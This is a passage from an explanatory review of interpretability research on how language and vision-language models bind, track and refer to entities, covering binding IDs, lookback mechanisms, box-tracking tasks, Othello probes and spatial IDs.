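- *Lexical:* the model records the word in the question, such as "Ann", and retrieves the item that goes with it.
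- *Reflexive:* the model has a pointer to the answer itself, such as "pie", and follows it back to where that word occurred.

All three normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
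| Other prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They took the activation at the last token of the other prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the original run. If that activation means "second group", the model should look up the second group of the original prompt and answer "jam". If it means "the item that goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it points directly to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the activation isn't used in retrieval, the model should still answer "tea".

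This design is good because a single replacement tests four hypotheses, each of which predicts a different word. Association between the words in the prompt doesn't explain the answers, since all four foods appear in both prompts.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the model seemed to represent the position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and mattered most in the middle.

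Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten tasks. The pattern also held when they varied the wording of each group.

Feng and Steinhardt's finding about position independence is compatible with a positional mechanism. Moving a stored activation changes where it appears to be, but the activation could already contain the number of its group. Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model confuses labels that lie close together. This fits the trouble with long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that activations from groups in the middle overlapped much more than those from the ends.

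### Why a model would need a pointer

The reflexive mechanism is indirect because attention runs only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea, because "tea" comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by finding an activation at "Tim" that includes information about tea.

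The model can solve the problem by storing a pointer back to "Tim" when it reads "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the first "tea" and follows it to "Tim". This account predicts that the reflexive mechanism should matter most when the answer comes first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern.

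The copied activation might hold the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. In the example, either would make the model answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the other prompt so that its answer was a word, such as "cod", that did not occur in the original prompt. If the activation held the answer, the model should answer "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to there.

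The model did not output "cod", but it did when the copied activation came from one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The model could therefore output an answer that was missing from the prompt, so the earlier activation does seem to hold a pointer.

### What the 95% agreement measures

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

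Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on its position in the list.

The formula scored 0.95 for how closely its predictions matched the behaviour of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The score compares the predicted probability distribution over the 20 groups with the model's own, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The positional mechanism alone, pointing at exactly one group, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a single point reduced the score from 0.95 to about 0.85.

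The fit is impressive for a formula with only about 44 adjustable numbers, especially since Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it on combinations of groups they had not used to fit it. But they averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination, which removes much of the variation between prompts. The formula may therefore predict individual answers much less well than it describes typical behaviour.

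They also put filler sentences between the groups, such as "this is a known fact". The mechanisms changed little at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Information about a pairing therefore persists through a fair amount of text, but it becomes less reliable, and the model may then return something from a neighbouring group.

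### Lookback

Pointers also appear in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which uses simple stories where two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. If a character never saw anyone fill the container in question, the right answer is "unknown".

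Prakash and colleagues found a recurring pattern in how the models answer, which they call a lookback. Attention judges how relevant an earlier position is by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at the earlier one. A lookback uses this in the following way:

1. The model gives an item a reference, for example "second character".
2. It copies this reference to an earlier token that holds useful information. The copy is the address, and the useful information is the payload.
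3. It copies the same reference to a later token, where it serves as a pointer.
4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward.

This is useful because the model reads the story before the question. It can store each drink with an address and retrieve it only if needed to answer the question.

In the example, "coffee" carries references to the second character and the second container, and the question contains the same references as pointers. A first lookback matches the pointers to the references at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". A second lookback uses that to retrieve the word "coffee".

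To test the last step in Llama 3 70B, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with new drinks, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is now "tea". They copied the activation at the last token of this story into the original run. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation held the drink itself. When they copied it from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

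"Beer" is wrong for both stories, since Carla never touches the beer in the original and the second story has no beer. The answer makes sense only if the copied activation meant "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. This result is better evidence than replacing Texas with California, because an activation that contained the answer itself would have produced "tea".

Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that state whether one character can see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her cup. As in the earlier example of Anna and the mayor, the model has to keep what is true apart from what someone knows. They found that the model stores information about who can see whom at the sentence that states it, and retrieves it while processing the question. Their account of what the model retrieves is tentative, because two characters are too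 few to distinguish some of the possibilities.

The stories are also very simple in other ways. Each experiment used 80 stories of the same form, all of which the model already answered correctly. The stories have only two characters, so "first" and "second" are enough to identify everyone, but in the longer lists, order alone becomes unreliable as the number of items grows.

### Mary, her sister and her bike

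In all these experiments, the model has to produce a word that is already in the text. Pronouns are harder, because the model has to choose an expression that fits whatever it is about to mention. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) compared two kinds of unfinished sentence. In one, John sees Mary and her sister, and the model has to supply the pronoun for whoever he waves at next. In the other, the sister is replaced by a bike.

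The natural continuation is "them" in the first sentence and "her" in the second, since people don't usually wave at bikes. "Them" refers to a group that the text has put together.

The models' preferences between singular and plural pronouns were similar to those psychologists have found in people. In a regression, a plural pronoun was about 33 percentage points more probable than a singular one for "Mary and David", but about 53 points less probable than a singular one for "Mary and her bike". When "Mary and David" was changed to "Mary with David", the plural became about 34 points less probable than the singular.

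Dang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each attention layer contains several heads, which each compute their own weights over the earlier tokens. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, three groups of heads stood out:

| Heads | Layer | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation | 13 | From each pronoun to whatever it refers to, such as from "he" to "John" |
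| Plurality formation | 17 | The whole of "Mary and her sister", but only "Mary and her" when "bike" follows |
| Pronoun selection | 23 | Both Mary and the sister before "them", but mainly Mary before "her" |

To test whether these heads affect the pronoun, Dang and colleagues replaced activations in the "sister" sentence with those from the matching "bike" sentence and measured how much the probability of "them" fell. Layer 23 was the only attention layer that directly affected the output, and its pronoun selection heads had the largest effect. These heads were sensitive to information from the position of "sister", some of which came from the plurality formation head in layer 17. Changing the selection heads' queries at the last token did not affect the prediction.

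So the model seems to compute whether Mary and her sister form a group before it selects the pronoun. Dang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a smaller Qwen model and in GPT-2.

Whether the heads keep track of entities is less clear. "Sister" refers to a person and "bike" to a thing, so the replaced activation could encode only that the noun is inanimate. A rule that favours "them" when "and" comes before a word for a person would explain the main result, including why "with" weakens it. Attention to "Mary" shows where the model gets its information, but not whether that information is about a woman or a capitalised noun.

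The templates make this difficult to settle. Every sentence has the same structure with two linked nouns, and Dang and colleagues tried only one variation on it. They acknowledge that the heads may not be specific to coreference, and that they know little about the role of the feed-forward networks, at least one of which strongly affected the probability of "them". A better test would keep the words the same and change the facts. In "Mary and her sister arrived, and then her sister left. John waved at", the natural pronoun is "her". If the names were exchanged so that Mary left, the pronoun would still be "her", but the selection heads should attend to the sister.

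### When the mapping does the work

Prakash et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. both rely on causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and makes the same change in the algorithm and the network. If their outputs keep matching, that is evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interventions where the two outputs agree.

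A variable may be spread over many numbers in an activation, so researchers often train a mapping that rearranges the activation before they make the replacement. Most use linear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without this restriction. They proved that some mapping always makes the network match the algorithm perfectly, under five assumptions:

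1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The idea behind the result is that if every text produces a different activation, an unrestricted mapping can identify the text from the activation. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network still produces the output, but the mapping carries out the algorithm. This is like Yetman's look-up table, except that the table is in the researcher's tool rather than in the model.

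Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested identifies the repeated name and then outputs the other one. With a sufficiently complex mapping, Pythia models with random parameters matched this algorithm almost perfectly, so a close match does not require a network to have learned anything.

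One good reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is that their theorem shows only that a mapping exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But their own mappings did work on test examples held back from training, which weakens this reply.

A better reply is to allow only linear mappings. With this restriction, random Pythia models no longer matched the algorithm, and the match improved during training at about the same rate as the model's ability to do the task. But linear mappings can miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts this way. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that the structure is missing, but a successful one is still some evidence that it is present, provided that a random network fails the same test.

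The main experiments on invented pairings are hardly affected, because they involve no trained mapping that could calculate the answer itself. Feng and Steinhardt copied complete activations or added an average difference between activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the complete activation at the last token. Prakash and colleagues trained a method to select part of the activation, but they also copied complete activations and got the same effects. An unmodified activation from one story made the model answer "beer" in another.

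### Directions that only seem to matter

Interventions can give misleading results even when the mapping is linear. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that changing part of an activation can have exactly the predicted effect even if the model doesn't normally use that part, because the change can activate what they call a dormant pathway.

A small example with three numbers shows how. Suppose a model has to say whether a text is about Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. The first number in its activation is 1 for France and −1 for Texas, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, though later layers would react strongly if it changed. The third is also 1 or −1, and this is the number that the model actually uses. The model answers "France" if its score is positive and "Texas" if it is negative:

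$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{second number} + \text{third number}$$

A researcher now guesses that the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ represents the city, and replaces the amount of that direction in a French text with the amount from a Texan one:

| Text and intervention | Activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 | France |
| Texan text | $(-1, 0, -1)$ | −1 | Texas |
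| French text, amount along $(1, 1, 0)$ replaced | $(0, -1, 1)$ | −1 | Texas |
| French text, first number replaced | $(-1, 0, 1)$ | 1 | France |
| French text, second number replaced | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 | France |

The answer changes to "Texas" as predicted, which makes the direction seem to represent the city, but replacing either of its two parts alone has no effect. The first part carries information that the model doesn't use, and the intervention moves that information into the second part, which the model never uses on ordinary text.

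Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers who replace part of an activation need additional evidence that the model really uses that part. In the example, testing the two halves of the direction separately would expose the problem. They don't conclude that the method is useless. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have published counterarguments to some critiques of this kind, but say that the methods may still introduce new information into a network.

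Copying a complete activation avoids this illusion, because the result is an activation that the model computed for some text. In the example it would be $(-1, 0, -1)$, with the dormant number still at 0. Feng and Steinhardt's label vectors are also fairly safe, because they are average differences between real activations, which are zero in any dimension that never varies. The directions that Gurnee and colleagues exchanged in Claude are more vulnerable, because the Jacobian lens picks directions by their effect on the output. In the example it would pick $(0, 2, 1)$, where the dormant number has the largest weight. That doesn't mean those results were illusory, but it is a reason to give more weight to the experiments with complete activations.

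### Is an index a reference?

These experiments show that models use some kind of index to track the items in a text. One could object that this has little to do with reference, because "second character" is a place in a list. A model could use that place to retrieve the right item, just as a cloakroom attendant can return the right coat by its number without knowing anything about the owner.

The linguist Lauri Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for an entity that a text introduces and can refer to again. In "Ann owns a bicycle. It is red", the first sentence introduces a bicycle, and "it" refers back to that bicycle. In "Ann does not own a bicycle. It is red", the first sentence introduces no bicycle, so "it" has nothing to refer to. A discourse referent is more than a place in a list, but it need not correspond to anything real. A novel can introduce hundreds of them without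 referring to a real person.

So bookkeeping is part of what speakers do when they follow a text, and the objection is right about what the index is but wrong to conclude that it is irrelevant. An index could be the machine-specific counterpart of a discourse referent. Whether it is one depends on whether it behaves like one:

- *It should collect information.* There is some evidence for this. Feng and Steinhardt found that exchanging labels also works in texts that link a name, a country and a hobby, and Prakash and colleagues found references that tie a drink to both a character and a container.
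- *Different expressions should be able to pick it up.* The binding experiments don't test this, because the questions repeat the names from the text. If the text says that Ann is a dentist, a question about "the dentist" should lead to the same index as a question about Ann.
- *It should belong to the entity and not to the statement.* In "Alice lives in France", both Alice and France get the label for the first pair. If a third sentence says that Alice loves pie, an index for Alice would still be the first, while an index for statements would be the third. The experiments mostly mention each item only once before the question, so they can't distinguish the two.
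- *It should appear only when the text introduces something.* Models may be unreliable here. Dang and colleagues cite a paper by Schuster and Linzen (2022), according to which transformer models sometimes refer to an entity that the sentence did not introduce.
- *Several of them should be able to form a group.* The experiment on Mary and her sister suggests that models can do this, but nobody has shown that the heads involved use the same index as the binding experiments.

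On the five criteria, the evidence for use is better for entities introduced in a text than for any entity learned in training, and so are the controls. Persistence is good over short texts and gets worse over long ones. The main gap is stability across expressions. The lexical mechanism may even work against it, because it matches a particular word, and "Paris" is the same word for both cities.

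The positional mechanism has an advantage when two things share a name, since it can still separate them. Suppose a text says "Ann lives in Paris, Texas. Pete lives in Paris, France", and the question is who could walk to the Louvre. The text doesn't mention the Louvre, so the model must combine the pairing in the prompt with what it learned in training about one of the cities. Feng and Steinhardt's capitals task requires a similar step from Thailand to Bangkok, but the country's name is enough to find the capital, whereas the name "Paris" doesn't settle which city is meant. If exchanging the indices on the two mentions of Paris changed the answer from Pete to Ann, while the model still placed the Louvre in France, the index would be connecting a person to what the model knows about one particular city.

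## Objects that are moved and removed: predicting errors from the mechanism

Most of the binding experiments used texts that stated each pairing once and never changed it. In ordinary texts, pairings can change, as when the woman from Paris, Texas, moves to France. A model that tracks entities then has to attach the new fact and drop the old one.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested this with short texts about seven numbered boxes. Each text gives the initial contents and then up to twelve operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". This is a small example, with the contents after each step:

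| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | book | apple | brain | empty |
| Move the book into Box 2 | empty | apple, book | brain | empty |
| Put the bell into Box 4 | empty | apple, book | brain, bell | empty |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5 | empty | apple, book | empty | brain, bell |

The right completion is "the apple and the book". A program that copied the initial description would get all four boxes wrong. A program that listed every object mentioned alongside a box would put the brain and the bell in Box 4, which is empty by the end. If nothing had moved, both programs would have been right about every box.

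Kim and Schuster had found that an earlier test, by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), allowed shortcuts like these. The test used texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a probe decoded the contents of about 76% of the beakers. But in 87.6% of cases the beaker was empty or had its original contents, so the probe could be right if the model had only copied the description or spotted a word like "drain". The probe was 86.8% accurate on those cases and 3.1% accurate on the rest.

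On the box task, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. A GPT-3.5 model still gave a box's exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on that box. The GPT models that did well had trained on a lot of code, where variables keep changing value, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supports a link between this training and tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes that tracking requires large models with extra training on code. It criticises the boxes as unnatural and reports much better tracking in ordinary narratives, where people also make many mistakes.

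### Gathering the contents when the question arrives

A model could solve the box task by keeping a record of every box and updating it after each operation, or by collecting what the text implies about a box only once the question names it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated which method models use, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained further on code.

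They trained linear probes on the activation at the last word of "Box 1 contains the", just before the answer. Suppose Box 1 now holds a peach, a watch and an apple, and Box 2 holds a clock. A global probe predicts the location of every object, including the clock. A local probe predicts only whether each object is in Box 1.

For objects the text mentioned, the global probes were less than 30% accurate, where chance is about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. A third set of probes accurately identified which objects the text had mentioned. So the activation had information about the clock, but little about which box it was in.

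The 90% accuracy overstates how well the local probes did, because most objects are not in the box in question. The probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their predictions that an object was in the box were correct. This is still far better than the same kind of probe did earlier in the text.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model updates each box's contents at the sentence that changes them, rather than at the end. At the box numbers in those sentences, probes for the current contents found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of their positive predictions were right. The model might instead work through the operations in order at the last word, one layer after another. If so, the contents before the final operation should be decodable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such pattern in CodeLlama-13B or the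 larger Llama 3.1 70B.

They conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question appears. This resembles the lookback mechanism and is consistent with the criterion of persistence. But it makes retrieval harder, because the model has to work out from the whole text which objects are no longer in the box.

A model can avoid some of this difficulty by keeping a running record of the contents in its text. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning.

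### A tag that removes an object from every box

The model handles objects that an operation puts into a box fairly easily. It binds them to the box, much as it does the initial contents. Removal is harder because the binding is already in the text, and the model has to avoid using it.

Tang and colleagues compared pairs of texts that differed only in whether they contained a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 1", and measured how this sentence changed each object's score as the next word. Most scores went up, but the removed object's score went up least, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

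This suggests that the model suppresses the object wherever it is. The difference can be written as a rough formula (not one from the paper). Let $b(o, q)$ be the score that object $o$ gets because the text places it in box $q$, and let $s$ be the strength of the suppression:

$$\text{removal from one box:}\quad b(o, q) - s \times \text{removed}(o, q)$$

$$\text{removal from every box:}\quad b(o, q) - s \times \text{removed}(o)$$

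In the original task, no two boxes contain the same kind of object, and removed objects never return. Once someone removes the apple, no box contains an apple, so both formulas give the right answer, and more questions of the same kind could not have distinguished them.

To find the suppression signal, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each pair of an object and a box as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". In a sentence that removes the jar from Box 2, the probes could detect a removal tag at both "jar" and "2". A careful solver would rely on the tag at the box number, because by then the sentence has specified both the object and the box.

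They then erased each tag in turn by ablating the directions the probe used. If the model relied on the tag, it should now name the jar as well as whatever else was in Box 2.

Erasing the tag at "jar" in the early layers brought the jar back. Erasing it at the box number did not, even when Tang and colleagues erased it in many layers at once or pushed the activation towards "exists". So the model carries decodable information about which box lost the jar, but this information doesn't appear to control the removal.

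Moves are hard to explain on this account because the tag also appears on an object that moves from one box to another. If the tag suppressed the object in every box, the model should fail to find it in its new box too. But Tang and colleagues ran their interventions on moves that the model had handled correctly, so the new binding must sometimes outweigh the tag. The tag probably makes the model less likely to name an object without ruling it out.

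### Three errors predicted in advance

If removal works everywhere, the model should make mistakes on texts where an object leaves one box but is still in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three cases that the original task never includes:

- *Removal from the wrong box.* The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
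- *Two objects with one label.* Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. After someone removes the pill from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain both of its objects.
- *Putting an object back.* The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should now contain the peach.

The failure rate is how often the model left out the hat, pill or peach. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag restored the missing object.

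| Test | 13B: failed | 13B: repaired | 70B: failed | 70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with one label | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Putting an object back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The smaller model failed often on all three tests, and the 70B model failed often on two. On the third, the 70B model was nearly perfect without any intervention, so the predicted error didn't appear. Its repair rate on that test means very little, since 1% of 300 texts is only three.

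The test with two pills is the most convincing because removing one of two pills is an ordinary instruction. Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a sensible reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The repairs also help to identify the cause. If the model had left out the second pill because the text was long or confusing, erasing a tag on one word should not have restored it in nearly three quarters of the failures. The rates are probably slightly too high, though, because they are for whichever layer worked best.

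The peach test is harder to interpret for the smaller model, CodeLlama-13B. Tang and colleagues attribute its low repair rate to the need to apply the two operations in the right order, which erasing a tag cannot fix. But the model also had trouble with texts that only put something into a box. It tended to name either the new objects or the original ones, and rarely both. Some of its failures to name the peach may therefore have nothing to do with removal, which would also explain why erasing the tag seldom helped.

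Erasing the tag also doesn't give the model the ability it lacked. It restores the pill in Box 3 by cancelling the removal, and on ordinary texts it makes the model name objects that really were removed. If the question had been about Box 0, the repaired model would probably have said the removed pill was still there. A real repair would instead make the model use the tag at the box number.

### Labels and individuals

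The removal tag is hard to dismiss as projection. Someone who read structure into the model's correct answers would most likely imagine a list of contents for each box, as a person would keep. The tag differs from such a list, and it implied that the model would wrongly leave out particular objects when given texts that the original task had not included. This happened in five of the six combinations of test and model. The interventions on Texas and France also tested specific predictions, but those were about the effects of changing the activations, while this one was about how an unaltered model would respond to new text.

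However, the tag is not much like referential organisation. The two pills share a label, as the two cities called Paris do, and keeping them apart requires separate structure for each. CodeLlama-13B instead seems to attach the removal to the label, which then counts against both pills. A simple rule about words, such as "make a noun less likely if it has followed 'remove'", would produce much the same mistakes. By the five criteria, the tag is decodable and used, but it fails the part of the stability criterion that requires separate structure for two things with the same name.

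The 70B model kept the second pill 73% of the time, so it must often use something better than a pure label rule. It may apply a weaker suppression that depends on the box, which would explain why a removed object fell further in the ranking when the question was about its own box. This still wouldn't show that the model has a record for each pill, since "pill, Box 3" is just a more specific label. A harder test would move both pills into one box, say that the first was bitter, and ask which box the bitter pill had started in.

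The cities may also be easier to separate than the pills, because a model has learned different facts about each Paris in training, while the pills differ only in their described locations. The failure with pills is therefore weak evidence about famous places and people, and stronger evidence about things a text introduces with a common noun.

### Board positions in Othello

Research on the board game Othello seems to contradict the finding that models keep no running record. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from 20 million randomly played games. Its input was only lists of squares such as "E6", with no rules or description of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. For a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, the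 error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a model with random parameters. One activation therefore contained nearly the whole board, whereas the global probes found no comparable record of all the boxes.

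The model also uses this information. Li and colleagues changed the activation until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain the second result, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

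Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) described the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which let them get an equally good result by adding a single vector (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the investigation with seven types of language model and reports more direct evidence for a representation of the board.

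The difference most likely comes from what each task requires before the end. An Othello model has to predict a legal move after every move, and the legal moves depend on discs all over the board. In a text about boxes, the contents of Box 5 usually don't affect the next word until someone asks about them. Training on ordinary text therefore does little to teach a model to keep the contents of all seven boxes up to date.

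It probably also matters whether the text names the objects that change. A move in Othello names only the square just played, not the discs it flips, so the model can't find the colour of E6 by looking up the last mention of E6. In Tang and colleagues' texts, every operation names the object it affects, and they suggest that this makes a running record less necessary. One version of Kim and Schuster's task could test this idea, because its instructions move the contents of one box to another without naming them. GPT-3.5 beat a baseline of informed guessing on these texts, but its advantage disappeared quickly as the number of operations grew. If Tang and colleagues are right about names, global probes should do better on a model that has learned to handle such texts well.

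Part of the difference could also come from the probes. Nanda and colleagues' probes kept improving up to around 100,000 training examples, while Tang and colleagues trained their global probes on roughly 5,000 sentences. The boxes might also be decodable in categories nobody has tried, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello. The low global accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the errors with the pills, which don't depend on a probe.

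The two findings are also closer than they seem. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing that the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't keep updating the previous board one move at a time, because it would need as many layers as the game has moves. The model must work out each board from the list of moves so far, which is also a kind of gathering. Late in the game, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may also use simpler rules that don't need every square.

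Othello also can't show whether a model separates individuals that share a label. Each of the 64 squares has its own name, and a player needs to know only what colour is on each square, not which disc is there. A model that organised everything by label could therefore still play legally.

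## Vision-language models: separating an object from its description

When a text describes which box an apple is in, a researcher can move the apple only by changing the words, so any change in the activations could come from the new wording rather than the apple's new location. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, avoid this problem. A researcher can move an object in the picture without changing the question, or ask a different question about the same picture.

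In these models, a network called a vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a vector for each one. The language model receives these vectors before the question and processes them much like tokens. Attention can therefore carry information from the image to the question, but not the other way.

### One scene, two changes

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, made both kinds of change in questions about left, right, above and below. Each question has a target, the object to be located, and a reference, the object that the answer is relative to. In an example from Paperno's slides, a red circle is to the left of a blue square:

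| | Scene, from left to right | Target | Reference | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red circle, blue square | red circle | blue square | left |
| Objects swapped | blue square, red circle | red circle | blue square | right |
| Roles swapped | red circle, blue square | blue square | red circle | right |

Swapping the objects changes the scene but not the question, and swapping the roles does the opposite. Both should reverse the answer.

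Song and colleagues ran these tests on the vision-language model, giving it either the image or a written description of the scene with a blank image. They also gave the description to the model's backbone, the text-only language model that its developers had started from.

### Accuracy and paired consistency

Paired consistency is the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. These are the percentages for three of the ten models, on photographs from a benchmark called What'sUp:

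| Model | Input | Accuracy | Consistency, roles swapped | Consistency, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Image | 88.9 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| | Text | 66.6 | 47.2 | 36.2 |
| | Text, backbone only | 45.4 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Image | 93.6 | 89.4 | 86.5 |
| | Text | 85.2 | 74.4 | 70.1 |
| | Text, backbone only | 64.2 | 31.0 | 36.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | Image | 84.5 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
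| | Text | 82.0 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| | Text, backbone only | 72.6 | 46.5 | 45.5 |

Consistency is harder partly because the model has to be right twice. If a model with accuracy $a$ made its mistakes independently, its consistency would be $a^2$. For the InternVL backbone this would be about 41%, but its consistency when the roles were swapped was only 31%, close to the minimum its accuracy allows ($2a - 1$, or about 28%). In about two thirds of the pairs, exactly one of its two answers was right, and in fewer than 3% both were wrong. We would expect this pattern from a model that often gives the same answer whichever object is the target.

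The most extreme cases were two language models from the Vicuna family. On simple drawings of coloured shapes they nearly always answered "left" or "above", so their accuracy was 50% and their consistency was 0%.

Models that can see the image make mistakes of this kind too. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in 64 to 93% of the errors made by three such models, the model gave the same relation after the two objects exchanged roles. The model might be failing to connect the relation to the right object, or ignoring the reference object and reporting which half of the picture the target is in.

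### How the position of an object reaches its name

The words "red circle" in the question are the same before and after the objects swap places. If the activation at those words changes with the circle's position, the information must have come from the image rather than from associations between words.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that the activations at an object's name carry the object's position. They ran models on photographs and their mirror images, then swapped activations between the two runs. Swapping the image activations affected the answer in early layers, and swapping the text activations affected it in later ones. Swapping only the activations at the objects' names affected it in a narrow band of layers in between. They call the part of these activations that carries position a spatial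 ID.

Song and colleagues calculated spatial IDs by subtracting from each activation $h$ the average activation $\mu_o$ for the same kind of object $o$, and then averaging what remained for each position $\pi$:

$$\text{ID}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h - \mu_o \mid \text{position} = \pi\,\right]$$

Suppose that activations at the objects' names contain two numbers:

| Object | On the left | On the right | Average |
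|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | $(4, 1)$ | $(6, 1)$ | $(5, 1)$ |
| Blue square | $(0, 5)$ | $(4, 5)$ | $(2, 5)$ |

Subtracting the averages leaves $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ for the circle and $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ for the square. Averaging across the two shapes gives an ID of $(-1.5, 0)$ for "left" and $(1.5, 0)$ for "right". To swap the two positions without changing the image or the question, a researcher would add $(3, 0)$ at the words "red circle" and subtract it at "blue square". If the model compares the two positions to get its answer, the answer should reverse.

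It usually did when the model had an image. The table gives the share of answers that reversed, at whichever layer worked best:

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Text | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Text, backbone only | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

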